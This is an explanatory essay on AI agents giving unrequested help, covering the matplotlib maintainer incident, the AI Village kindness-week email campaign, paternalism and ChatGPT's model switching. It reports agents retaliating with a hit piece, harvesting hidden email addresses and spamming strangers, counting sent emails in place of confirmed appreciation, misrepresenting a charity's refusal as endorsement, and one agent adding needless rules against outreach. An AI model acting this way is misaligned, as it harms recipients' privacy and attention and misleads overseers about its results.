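# Unwanted help from AI agents with benevolent goals

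## What unrequested help is and what it can cost

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, such as writing and running code, browsing the web or sending email. Some people give an agent a general goal of doing good and leave it to find someone to help. Most of the people it finds have not asked for help, and some would rather be left alone.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, met such an agent in February 2026. Matplotlib is a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. An agent called MJ Rathbun sent the project a pull request, a proposed code change that a maintainer reviews before it goes in. According to Willison (2026), it answered an issue labeled "Good first issue" about a possible minor speed-up. Shambaugh closed the pull request, and the agent responded by publishing a hit piece on him. In *An AI Agent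 Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions and strained the reviewers, so the project now required a human who understood the change to stand behind any new code. The maintainers also keep some easy issues for people new to open source to learn on, and even a flawless fix from an agent would have used one up.

In a later post, *The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh published an account from the anonymous person who ran the agent, who said its main instruction was "Find bugs in science-related open source projects. Fix them. Open PRs." Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote its attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that there was no agent. The review burden would have been much the same in each case.

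### Terms

The principal is the person or organisation that gave the agent its goal, here the operator. The recipient is the person the help is for. One person can be both, as when an assistant tidies its user's calendar, or the recipient can be someone who has never dealt with the agent. In the matplotlib case, "recipient" fits the maintainers a little awkwardly, since a faster library would mostly have benefited its users, but the maintainers received the help and had to decide what to do with it.

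A benevolent goal is an instruction to benefit people that lets the agent choose whom to help and how. The clearest example is the goal in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), which led a group of agents to send hundreds of thank-you emails to developers and educators. The instruction given to the agent MJ Rathbun fits this definition less well because it specified a kind of task and didn't mention beneficiaries, but it still let the agent choose which projects to improve.

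Help can come with or without a request. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) calls these two kinds "reactive" and "anticipatory" help, and other authors call the second kind "unsolicited" or "proactive". The paper also distinguishes offering help, which means proposing it and waiting for a yes, from providing it, which means delivering it at once. A pull request is formally an offer, since nothing changes until a maintainer accepts it, but the work is already done and the maintainer has to read it before they can sensibly say yes. A thank-you email is provided help, because it arrives before the recipient can decline it.

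*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines proactive help relative to the instruction the agent already has. Setting a new subgoal counts as proactive, as does committing the user to an outside action that the instruction did not entail. A reminder that the user set in advance does not count, even though the agent starts the exchange, and neither does choosing the wording of a letter the user asked for. Under this definition, one errand can include both requested and unrequested help.

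### Welcome, unwelcome and refused

Suppose an AI agent sends a maintainer a correct fix for a bug that has been holding up a release. She didn't ask for it, but she is delighted. Her colleague on another project gets an equally good fix, but he would have said no if anyone had asked, because he was saving the bug for a student. On a third project, an agent submits a fix even though the contribution guide prohibits code from agents.

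Unrequested help includes both help the person would welcome and help the person would decline. People often call both "unwanted" or "unsolicited", but they need different remedies. They can look exactly the same when the agent acts, because the person has said neither yes nor no. The difference is how the person would answer if asked beforehand and given the relevant facts, though people are sometimes grateful afterwards for help they would have declined. An agent that misjudges that answer has made an error of knowledge. The error can be a false alarm, where the agent gives help the person did not want, or a miss, where it withholds help the person did want.

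When a person has stated that they don't want help, the agent can usually find and read that refusal, and helping anyway overrides the person's answer. Asking can show whether help is welcome, but asking again after a refusal imposes on the person further.

The matplotlib case counts as refused help rather than merely unrequested help, because the project had explained its policy on AI contributions in its public guidelines. The "Good first issue" label resembles a request, but it was meant for human newcomers. Many refusals that agents meet will be general notices like these guidelines, written before the agent arrived.

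### How much of this is paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices, without consent, for that person's own good. Critics of unwelcome help reach for the word easily, and much of the time it does not fit. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes that one party acts paternalistically towards another by doing something, or by leaving it undone, when:

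1. the act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
2. the other has not consented to it;
3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other's welfare, or in some way promote their interests, values or good.

MJ Rathbun's pull request does not meet the interference condition, because Shambaugh spent time on it but still made the decision, and rejected it. A thank-you email does not meet the condition either. An assistant that hides a worrying message from its user until Monday so that she can enjoy her weekend meets all the conditions. Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has a right to have among the clear cases of interference, the user has not agreed, and the motive is her own good.

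The consent condition covers acts a person doesn't know about as well as acts she objects to, because in both cases she hasn't consented. So the assistant behaves paternalistically even if its user would have welcomed the quiet weekend had it asked her.

Dworkin finds interference the hardest condition of paternalism to define. He leaves open whether a wife limits her husband's liberty by hiding her sleeping pills from him because he may be suicidal. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition, which includes interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on liberty, and covers acts that are merely indifferent to the person's values. An assistant that drops the less healthy restaurants from a list without telling the user is probably paternalistic under this definition, but it may not be under a narrow one, since the user can still eat wherever she likes.

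Philosophers who accept some paternalism disagree about how much. The standard example, from John Stuart Mill, is a man about to cross a damaged bridge who can't be warned in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then. Dworkin frames the soft view as one about what the state may do. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, states it without that limit, saying that paternalism can be justifiable only where the person did not choose the restricted action in a substantially voluntary way.

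If a user is about to send money to an apparent swindler, soft paternalism would allow an agent to pause and warn the user, then make the transfer if the user confirms it. Blocking the transfer after the user has confirmed it would be hard paternalism. The bridge example also depends on there being no way to communicate the danger. An agent can nearly always send a message, so soft paternalism seems to justify little beyond the pause and the warning.

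### What the help can cost

Help that interferes with nobody's choices can still be a burden. The costs are of several kinds:

- Attention. Kgomo, in *When the Senders Are Machines*, describes an email from an agent with an unrequested critique of how a publishing tool presented itself; it closed politely with "no is a complete answer", by which point Kgomo had read it.
- Self-threat, the feeling that an event calls one's competence or independence into question. In a scenario that Harari and Amir gave to working adults, a message from ChatGPT pops up during work on a client presentation: "Hey, let me help you with this."
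- Felt obligation. Agents on a platform called iLands do tasks for people who never asked and then request money, as Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, reports. (That goal is hardly benevolent, but a real favour can create the same sense of debt.)
- Lost freedom of choice. Matt Robb let Muse, an agent made by Meta, handle the sale of a keyboard, and it accepted a buyer's offer without telling him, according to Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*.
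- Exposure of personal details. Muse also gave that buyer Robb's home address, a disclosure that Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, reports as well.
- Work to undo or check the help. Selland (2026), in *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI and It Needs to Pipe Down*, recounts having to switch off an uninvited Apple workout coach separately for each type of exercise.

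Losing a choice can provoke what researchers call reactance, the motivation to win back a freedom that feels threatened.

Even good help can be unwelcome. Harari and Amir point out that a person can value the help itself and still dislike what accepting it seems to imply. If an agent offers help instead of providing it, the recipient can decline and prevent the harms that come from acting, such as a deal being struck or an address being given out. But the recipient has still had to consider the offer, and may already feel slighted by it.

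### Why the principal does not notice

Users who are annoyed by an agent's unrequested help can switch the agent off themselves. Selland needed several workouts to find the setting, but had good reason to keep looking. When the help goes to a stranger instead, the stranger has no such setting. Shambaugh could close one pull request and later ask the operator to shut the agent down, but didn't know who the operator was.

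According to the account Shambaugh published, the agent kept a blog so that its operator could check on its work without getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". This protected the operator's attention, but the maintainers dealing with the agent had no similar protection.

Opening a pull request used to take enough work to keep contributors roughly in step with reviewers. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes how this changed at Apache DataFusion, a database project. The work was once evidence that the sender cared, but creating a pull request now takes far less effort than reviewing one. DataFusion had about 300 open requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, and one account opened twelve in under three hours. Some of the code Lamb receives is correct but solves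 a problem nobody has. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, thinks the senders are "mostly trying to help" but are overwhelming the maintainers.

Even a well-meaning operator can misjudge whether an agent's requests help. Suppose each request takes maintainers half an hour to review, and a good fix saves them five hours. They save time overall only if more than one request in ten is good. An operator who spends one minute per request and values the maintainers' five hours as much as they do, but forgets the review time, will think the requests are worth sending if more than one in 300 is good. If the actual rate is between one in 300 and one in ten, the operator believes the agent is doing good while the maintainers lose time.

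It is harder to say how often real projects fall into that gap. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-value AI output. The number of these requests rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days. This shows that matplotlib's trouble was not an isolated case. But the sample contains only requests that maintainers disliked, including a few flagged only because they looked AI-made, so it doesn't give a rate for AI-written help in general.

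### Four positions

There are four main views of what an agent with a benevolent goal should do about people who have not asked.

- It should help whenever it expects the help to do good.
- It should ask first, and do nothing further until the recipient says yes.
- It should help only people who have opted in, meaning signed up for help, and leave everyone else alone. (Under the reverse arrangement, opt-out, help goes to everyone who has not refused.)
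- It should infer who wants help from whatever signs it has, and act or keep quiet accordingly.

These approaches overlap in practice. An's *When Should the Agent Speak?* organises its survey of always-on assistants around the rule that an agent should intervene only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. This is a natural way to formalise inference, but a careful believer in helping whenever it does good might accept the same rule after counting the recipient's costs. Tang and colleagues let an agent choose among staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. Their agent infers when help would be useful, but it needs verified permission before it does anything that requires authorisation, and a guess that the person would agree never counts as permission.

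People disagree about whether a person's choice to accept or refuse help matters separately from the good the help would do. Dworkin observes that if a person's good includes making their own decisions, then whether interference leaves them better off is partly a question of values, which measurement alone can't settle. An agent that counts only health, money or hours saved will find more occasions to help than one that also counts the person's freedom to decide.

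The remaining disagreements depend more on facts. If people resist unrequested help mainly because it takes a decision away from them, asking first prevents most of the harm, but it does much less if the offer itself is hurtful. Human customs about neighbourly favours are a poor guide if people receive the same favour differently from a machine. Inferring whether someone wants help works only as well as the agent can read the signs. Opt-in requires very little such reading and produces few false alarms, but it misses everyone who would have welcomed help and didn't know they could sign up.

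## An experiment in which AI agents were told to be kind

The AI Village is a project run by Sage, a small non-profit, in which AI agents from several companies pursue a shared goal while the public watches. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Gmail account, and the agents coordinate in a group chat. Sage's staff set a new goal every week or so and otherwise mostly leave the agents alone. From 22 to 26 December 2025 the goal was to do random acts of kindness, and the ten agents mostly sent thank-you emails.

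The main record of that week is a day-by-day summary on AI Digest, Sage's website for the project. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic and one of the ten agents, wrote it. The site warns that the summary might contain inaccuracies.

### The goal

Adam Binksmith, who co-created the Village, announced the goal in the group chat. He asked the agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, for a variety of people. They had to "get confirmation that the act of kindness is appreciated for it to count". He also recommended trying many different things in parallel.

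The confirmation rule gives agents some reason to find out what people like, because an email that annoys its recipient scores nothing. But recipients can confirm that an email was welcome only after reading it, and writing back takes more of their attention. The rule also sets no penalty for acts that people dislike, so an agent that sent a thousand emails and got ten grateful replies would outscore one that sent five and got a grateful reply to each.

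### Four days of email

Within minutes the agents had divided up the work. Claude Haiku 4.5 would thank people in the AI community, Claude Opus 4.5 would email open-source maintainers, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs in projects on GitHub. Opus wrote first to Denis Pushkarev, who maintains the JavaScript library core-js. By the end of the day Opus had sent 11 emails and Haiku 24. The agents tracked their work in spreadsheets and made up a procedure called "Law M" to verify each email, which was to check for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then look for the email in the Sent folder. One agent announced that it had appreciated all nine of its teammates, although Binksmith had asked the agents to be kind to humans.

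A few people had replied by 23 December. Binksmith pointed out a technical limitation to DeepSeek-V3.2, and Isaac Druin sent it detailed feedback. Most people did not answer, which the agents interpreted optimistically, according to the summary. Haiku's total reached 31 emails, Opus sent 12, and a Claude Sonnet agent sent 14 to people who blog about crafts.

On Christmas Eve, Haiku wrote to Linux creator Linus Torvalds, JavaScript creator Brendan Eich and the investor Paul Graham. The count of "verified acts" stood at 118. Opus had meanwhile worked out how to get email addresses that GitHub users had chosen to hide on their profiles. Adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change brings up a plain-text version that includes the author's email address.

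By Christmas Day the count was 157 emails, and Haiku had moved on to the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Geoffrey Hinton. It isn't clear whether the 157 covers Haiku alone or the whole group, and the top of the same page mentions hundreds of emails. The agents had one confirmed positive response, a warm reply from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada about her chair-caning business, and they took it as validation of the campaign.

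The email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, is the best documented. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the Village's logs to reconstruct how it was sent. Opus found Pike's address with the .patch trick and reported this at 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day. Its working session ended three times before it could finish, but six minutes after finding the address it had typed six paragraphs of praise, clicked Send, and confirmed that its Sent folder had gone from 58 emails to 59. It then considered writing to Torvalds and Eich, whom Haiku had emailed the day before. None of the log entries that Willison published show Opus considering whether Pike would want to hear from it.

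### Complaints and new rules

Dan Abramov, a developer known for his work on the React library, replied that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked for confirmation that Opus had raised this with the other agents. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied only "Stop." Pike posted the email he had received on the social network Bluesky and wrote, with a lot of swearing, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." He was angry about what the AI industry does to the planet and society, and about its "vile machines" thanking him. His reaction is hard to use as evidence about unrequested thanks in general, since he might have disliked an AI-written note however it reached him.

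The summary dates Abramov's and van Rossum's complaints to 18:10 on Christmas Day. But in the log that Willison found, Opus emailed van Rossum at 10:28 a.m. Pacific time (18:28 UTC), so van Rossum can't have been answering that email at 18:10. The summary also quotes an agent's remark that the complaints validated "Adam's new policy", which suggests that Binksmith's rule against such emails came first. Both details make sense if the complaints came on 26 December. The order matters because the summary describes the agents as changing course impressively fast once someone explained the problem. If the rule came first, they stopped because their principal told them to, and nobody knows whether they would have stopped if only a recipient had complained.

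On 26 December Binksmith told the agents to send no unrequested emails to anyone who hadn't contacted them first. They dropped the campaigns and began preparing contributions to open-source projects. Thirty-seven minutes later he ruled out GitHub pull requests and comments as well. (The matplotlib dispute came less than two months later.)

The agents then wrote a guide to "pull-based, consent-centric kindness", with a decision tree for judging proposed acts. Atlas Goldberg, a community member who had contacted Opus for an interview, suggested an opt-in website where people could ask for help. Within hours the agents had built a working request form with consent checkboxes and a limit on how often people could submit it. They sent Binksmith a detailed request for approval and watched Gmail for the rest of the afternoon, but received no answer before the goal ended.

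### The earlier emails

The Village's agents had emailed strangers before. In October 2025 Sage gave them another benevolent goal, to reduce global poverty as much as they could, and in November it asked them to create a popular daily puzzle game. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails over two weeks. Some were addressed to charities, to promote a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and others to game journalists. Most contained factual errors or made-up information. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anybody.

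One charity, Heifer International, did answer, but two of its representatives each turned the agents down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity had at least engaged with the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". After a few dozen more emails, the agents were telling other charities that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. In AI Digest's summary of the poverty goal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that no charities had responded, which is another reason to be careful with these summaries.

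The agents already had a habit of contacting strangers in the autumn, but they did limited damage because they were bad at it. By December they could find real addresses, including hidden ones.

### Where the agents went wrong

The score on Christmas Day was about 1 under Binksmith's rule, since one recipient had confirmed that the kindness was welcome. The agents recorded 157 because they counted emails that Gmail had sent, which an agent can check by itself in seconds, instead of acts that recipients appreciated. Law M led them to check very thoroughly that the emails had been sent, although this didn't show whether they were welcome.

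GPT-5.2 sent The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches research computing, an email with "no reply needed" in the subject line. This was considerate because it spared the recipient a chore, but it also made it almost certain that the email wouldn't count toward the goal, which required a confirmation. An agent that took both that requirement and the recipient's time seriously would probably have looked for another kind of act, such as answering a question someone had already asked in public.

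Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, argues in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that open-ended goals often come without a measure of success, so agents invent their own signals that they are done, and often the wrong ones. This only partly explains the spreadsheets, because the agents did have a measure of success in the kindness week. It depended on other people and hardly changed, while the Sent folder grew every quarter of an hour.

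Most recipients didn't reply, and their silence didn't show whether they liked the emails. Suppose that one in twenty pleased recipients writes back, and so does one in twenty annoyed recipients. Then 157 emails produce about eight replies whether nearly everyone was pleased or nearly everyone was annoyed. The replies would be informative, but there were very few. Among the reactions on record that clearly judged the emails, one was warm and three were hostile, and two of the hostile ones may have arrived only after the campaign was over. Three famous programmers are also not a fair sample of everyone the agents wrote to. The sensible conclusion on 23 December was that the agents didn't know whether people liked the emails. They could have paused there or asked a few people, though either would have lowered their count.

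Research on human kindness gives some support to the idea of sending an unprompted thank-you. The problem was that the agents had no way of noticing if their messages were going over badly, and they kept sending them anyway.

### Willison's criticism and Binksmith's reply

Willison mainly objects that the experiment wasted the time of people who had nothing to do with it. He thinks Tekofsky's article about the autumn emails misses the point by concentrating on their errors. Agents will obviously make mistakes, he says, and the problem is letting them email real people without human review. He thinks whether to take up a stranger's time should remain "a uniquely human decision". He also disliked the emails' signature, "Claude Opus 4.5", which led some readers to blame Anthropic for an experiment it wasn't running.

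Binksmith replied that Sage hadn't thought hard about the question because the agents hadn't emailed many people until recently. The agents have email accounts because Sage wants to see how they handle real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He conceded that Sage should probably have changed the prompt sooner, when the agents began emailing organisations during the poverty goal. He expected the time wasted to be "pretty minimal", but he decided to add the rule because of Pike's experience and because the reception was more negative than Sage had predicted. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking quotes him defending the observation of agents with open-ended goals as "generally valuable and important".

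Binksmith seems to be right about the time. If each of the 157 emails took a minute to read, reading them all took less than three hours in total. But this doesn't address Willison's objection to the lack of any human decision behind the emails, or account for how angry some recipients were. Commenters were similarly divided in a thread that suralind started on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One called the email harmless and less bad than normal spam, while another thought it unethical to experiment on unwilling participants.

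They agreed that Sage needed to give the agents an instruction even if it cut off their email accounts. Willison at first thought cutting off the accounts would be enough, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for free webmail elsewhere.

### How much one case can show

Sage claims little for the project. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky calls it "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". It shows that agents with a benevolent goal can behave like this, but not how often they would. The Village runs a single copy of each model, with months of accumulated memory, and the agents copy one another's ideas. Binksmith's message also asked for "as many" acts as possible. Nobody ran the same week with a request for one very good act, so it's unclear how much of the agents' counting was due to the wording. Tekofsky also mentions that the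 agents responded to requests from viewers, so some of the week's help was solicited.

Sage has since opened the transcripts to researchers, who could use them to establish whose count reached 157 and when the complaints arrived. The transcripts don't show what the recipients who didn't reply thought, and finding out would require emailing them again with a survey.

The practice isn't confined to one project. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) published two emails that he received in one month. One sender introduced itself as an autonomous Claude agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. That goal was hardly benevolent, but the email made much the same demand on the recipient's attention.

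### Rule changes in 2026

Sage later adopted something close to the human review that Willison wanted. By June 2026, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, an agent that wanted to contact a person had to send Sage's staff the recipient and the text. The staff approved a message only if they expected it to provide substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explains that agents would often overestimate this value or fail to consider it. The recipient still had no say beforehand, so the change replaced the agent's guess about what would help with a human's guess. Agents needed no approval to reply to people who wrote to them first or to contact other AI agents.

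Goals that relied less on contacting strangers had mixed results. In February 2026 the agents tried to get a public park cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports that nobody answered their formal requests for human helpers, but 13 people signed up as volunteers, and one of them cleaned a park in Philadelphia before the planned event. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) describes how, in June, agents built a website of first-aid guides on 14 topics. The guides bothered nobody, but when Binksmith asked the agents to reassess whether their approach was working, they estimated its reach at roughly zero.

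In a post comparing its agents with OpenAI's, AI Village reports that over the summer of 2026 some newer agents, those running GPT-5.6, began to restrict their own outreach more strictly than Sage's prompts required. One of them, Luna, filled its memory with rules against messaging or bothering anyone, even though its assigned goal was to reach out to other AI agents.

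## The case for helping without being asked

Laurie Blake of Caning Canada never asked for an email about her chair-caning business, but she was pleased to get one. She probably wouldn't have received it if agents had to wait to be asked. She couldn't have requested an email she had no reason to expect, and few people would sign up to receive praise from a machine. An agent that helps whenever it expects to do good can reach people like her. Waiting to be asked also leaves people worse off, but they are easy to overlook because nothing visibly happens to them.

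Some AI researchers share part of this worry. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) think the field has concentrated so heavily on preventing harm that a system can be safe without doing people much good. They list being mostly reactive among its failures. But they support only a limited version of helping unasked, because they do not want AI to impose a view of the good life on anyone.

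### The cost of waiting

Some people can't ask for help, such as a small child who doesn't know how or a man who has collapsed. Others could ask but don't know they need help, such as a shop owner whose customer records are exposed on the internet. If an agent found the records, hardly anyone would want it to wait for her to ask before telling her.

When the agent can send a message, asking first looks like an easy compromise. The trouble is that many people don't answer messages, including some who would have liked the help. Suppose that:

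- a fraction *p* of recipients would welcome the help, which is worth *b* to each of them;
- the others each lose *c* if they get it;
- a question costs everyone *a* in attention;
- only a fraction *r* of the people who would welcome the help reply to the question.

Helping everyone is then worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* per person. Asking first is worth *rpb* − *a*, if the agent helps only those who say yes. Helping without asking comes out ahead when

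(1 − *r*)*pb* + *a* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

Suppose a favour saves an hour for each person who wants it and wastes 20 minutes for everyone else, while asking first means each person spends two minutes reading the question. If 30% of the people who want the favour reply, helping without asking is better whenever more than about 29% of recipients would welcome it. If all of them reply, the threshold rises to 90%. The argument for helping without asking therefore depends heavily on people not replying. That is a realistic assumption for cold emails, since most of the people the AI Village's agents wrote to never replied.

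The formula's results depend on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. An agent that leaves out the recipient's irritation or sense of debt, much as the operator forgot the maintainers' review time, will set *c* too low and help too often. The formula also treats a refusal as only a lost benefit, which people who think consent matters in itself will reject.

### Why people ask for too little

Even people who could ask for help often don't, partly because they misjudge how others will respond. In *If You Need Help, Just Ask* (2008), Flynn and Lake had participants get five strangers to fill in a questionnaire. The participants expected to approach about 20 people but needed only about ten. In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped* (2022), Zhao and Epley found that people who needed help also underestimated how good the helper would feel and overestimated the inconvenience.

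People hold back from offering help too. In *Too Reluctant to Reach Out* (Dungan, Munguia Gomez and Epley, 2022), students sent messages of support to people they knew, and the recipients responded more positively than the students expected. *A Little Good Goes an Unexpectedly Long Way*, by Kumar and Epley, summarizes this work and reports that people expect a cooler response from distant acquaintances than from close friends, although both respond about equally warmly.

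The research on asking for help is weaker evidence for letting AI agents help unasked than it first seems. The participants worried about imposing on another person, but asking a chatbot imposes on nobody, so people may be less reluctant to ask a machine. And if helpers mind requests less than we think, one obvious remedy is to ask more often, which doesn't require anyone to help unasked. The research on offering support is more relevant because the recipients hadn't necessarily requested anything. It suggests that fear of being unwelcome is a poor reason for a person to stay silent.

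### Experiments on random acts of kindness

The best evidence that people enjoy unrequested kindness comes from eight experiments by Kumar and Epley. Kumar's Scientific American article, *Kindness Can Have Unexpectedly Positive Consequences*, puts the total number of participants at about 1,000. Kumar and Epley defined a random act of kindness as an unexpected act done for someone else without expecting anything in return. In most of the experiments, the giver predicted the recipient's mood, and the recipient then reported their actual mood. Both used a scale on which 0 was the recipient's usual mood, −5 was far worse and 5 was far better. Both also rated how "big" the act was from 0 to 10.

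In the first experiment, 106 MBA students did 192 kind acts, such as buying coffee, baking or giving someone a lift home. The researchers had permission to contact 86 recipients, and 66 completed the survey. The recipients felt better than the students had predicted and thought the acts were bigger. They also felt less awkward than the students had feared, but two later experiments did not replicate this result. In the second experiment, people on a university campus wrote cards to someone they knew, and the 55 recipients who answered were also happier than the writers had predicted, but by a smaller margin.

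Recipients who disliked the gesture might be less likely to fill in a survey, so the researchers also ran experiments in which every recipient responded. At a Chicago ice rink, they gave 75 visitors a hot chocolate to give to a stranger. In a laboratory, participants chose a small gift, such as a chocolate bar or lip balm, for a partner they had never met.

The next two experiments tested why givers underestimate how good recipients will feel. In one, some recipients learned that another participant had given up a cupcake for them, while others got the same kind of cupcake as payment for taking part. The other experiment made the same comparison in a laboratory with small gifts. The payment groups had no giver, so a separate participant guessed how the recipient would feel.

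| Gift | Pairs | Predicted mood | Actual mood | Size, giver or guesser | Size, recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot chocolate, as a kindness | 75 | 2.73 | 3.52 | 3.76 | 7.00 |
| Laboratory gift, as a kindness | 49 | 2.08 | 3.47 | 2.67 | 7.27 |
| Cupcake, as a kindness | 49 | 2.96 | 3.51 | 6.35 | 7.41 |
| Cupcake, as payment | 50 | 2.72 | 2.86 | 5.70 | 5.62 |
| Second laboratory gift, as a kindness | 41 | 2.68 | 3.63 | 5.29 | 8.39 |
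| Second laboratory gift, as payment | 46 | 2.07 | 2.87 | 5.22 | 5.57 |

Kumar and Epley's explanation is that givers think mostly about the thing they are giving, while recipients also respond to the warmth behind it. This fits the cupcake results, where the guesses were about right when the cupcake was a payment and too low when it was a kindness. But the difference in the gap between the two groups was only marginally significant for the size ratings (p = 0.089), and there was no sign of one for mood. In the laboratory version, the difference was clear for size but again absent for mood, and people underestimated how much recipients enjoyed the gift even when it came as payment. Warmth probably explains only part of the gap.

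Kindness also made recipients more generous to others. In the second laboratory experiment, each recipient divided $100 between themselves and an unknown third person. Those who had received a kindness gave away $48.02 on average, and those who had received payment gave $41.20. The givers had predicted $40.85.

The last two experiments tested whether low expectations discourage people from being kind. Among 101 students, those who expected a potential recipient to be happier were somewhat more likely to say they would do the act (an average correlation of 0.21), but how big they expected the act to seem to the recipient made no significant difference. In the other experiment, 100 people received a $5 coffee card to keep or give to a friend they hadn't seen for a year. Those prompted to think about warmth instead of whether the gift was the right one were more interested in giving it away,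 and 60% did so, compared with 50% of the others. That difference could easily be chance in a sample this small.

### From cupcakes to emails

These results suggest that buying a stranger a coffee is a good idea. At the ice rink, the average recipient's mood was three standard deviations above "no different than normal", so very few people can have felt worse for getting a hot chocolate. If unrequested help from AI agents went this well, false alarms would hardly matter.

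There are reasons to doubt that it would. Most people like hot chocolate on a cold day, and it takes no work to receive. The researchers also asked the strangers at the rink to take part, and all 75 agreed. Being asked gave them some chance to say no, which people who get an email from an agent don't have.

The warmth account creates another problem for thank-you emails, which offer little except warmth. A cupcake given as payment still put people in a good mood (2.86, against 3.51 when it was given as a kindness), so an agent that delivers something useful could do a lot of good even if it conveys no warmth. The human givers also gave up something they could have kept, while an agent that sends an email gives up nothing comparable. Whether people find its kindness warm anyway would have to be tested in experiments on machines. Kumar and Epley would expect very different results when an act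 seems less kind to the recipient than it was meant to be. Rob Pike's reaction to his email is an extreme example.

The experiments also concern an error that agents may not make. People are too pessimistic about how others will receive their kindness, so they should probably be kind more often than feels natural. The Village's agents appear to have made the opposite error, since Binksmith found that they often overestimated the value of their messages. Telling an overconfident agent to be bolder would make the problem worse. The case for acting on expected benefit is strong only if the agent's expectations are roughly accurate, or at least no more hopeful than the recipients' own reports.

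### When the person would say no

The argument so far applies to people who haven't said whether they want help. A stronger version holds that an agent may sometimes act against a person's stated wish.

The usual starting point is Mill's example of an unsafe bridge in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that if a man is about to cross the bridge and there is no time to warn him, an onlooker may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river.

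Mill's argument for stopping the man applies only if the bridge is known to be unsafe. If there is only a danger of harm, Mill thinks only the man himself can judge whether the risk is worth taking, so the onlooker should warn him and let him go. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too agitated or absorbed to reflect. An agent that watches its user transfer money to a probable swindler is rarely as certain as someone looking at a broken bridge. But the user may be too frightened to think clearly, in which case Mill's exception gives the agent some room to hold the payment back.

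The case is harder when the person understands the risk but the agent still expects them to regret the choice. Suppose a user tells her assistant at 2 a.m. to send an angry resignation letter, and the assistant holds it until 9 a.m. because it expects her to be grateful. Its defender can argue that obeying her wish at 2 a.m. means ignoring the one she has at 9 a.m. Approval in the moment is also an imperfect guide, since users approve of some answers they later regret.

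But the assistant has to predict the nine o'clock wish, while she has actually expressed the other one. The prediction is also difficult to check afterwards. If she is relieved in the morning, the assistant may have saved her from a mistake, or she may have lost her nerve about a job she was right to leave. In either case, an agent that treats her relief as proof that it was right to intervene will become more confident each time.

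A user can avoid the problem by deciding in advance. If she had earlier told the assistant to hold anything she writes after midnight, it would be following her own rule when it did so. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals for them. They would accept an AI that pushes a user quite hard towards long-term aims, as long as the user chose it.

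### ChatGPT's breaks and model switches

The milder of two interventions OpenAI tried on ChatGPT users in 2025 was a reminder to take breaks. On 4 August, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* announced "gentle reminders during long sessions to encourage breaks". OpenAI asked users in a pop-up whether it was a good time for a break, and they could click to keep chatting. Users didn't request this help, but it takes little of their attention and leaves the decision to them.

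OpenAI announced the stronger intervention on 2 September, after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company in late August. It wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". The case for acting without a request is about as strong here as it can be, because a person in acute distress may be in the state Mill had in mind, may not ask for a more careful model, and could die if nobody intervenes.

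By the end of September, people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many users were attached to, noticed that a different model was answering some of their emotional messages. Many objected that they had paid for a choice and that OpenAI was treating adults like children. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that users could find out which model was active by asking. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company's caution about mental health had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He said OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases.

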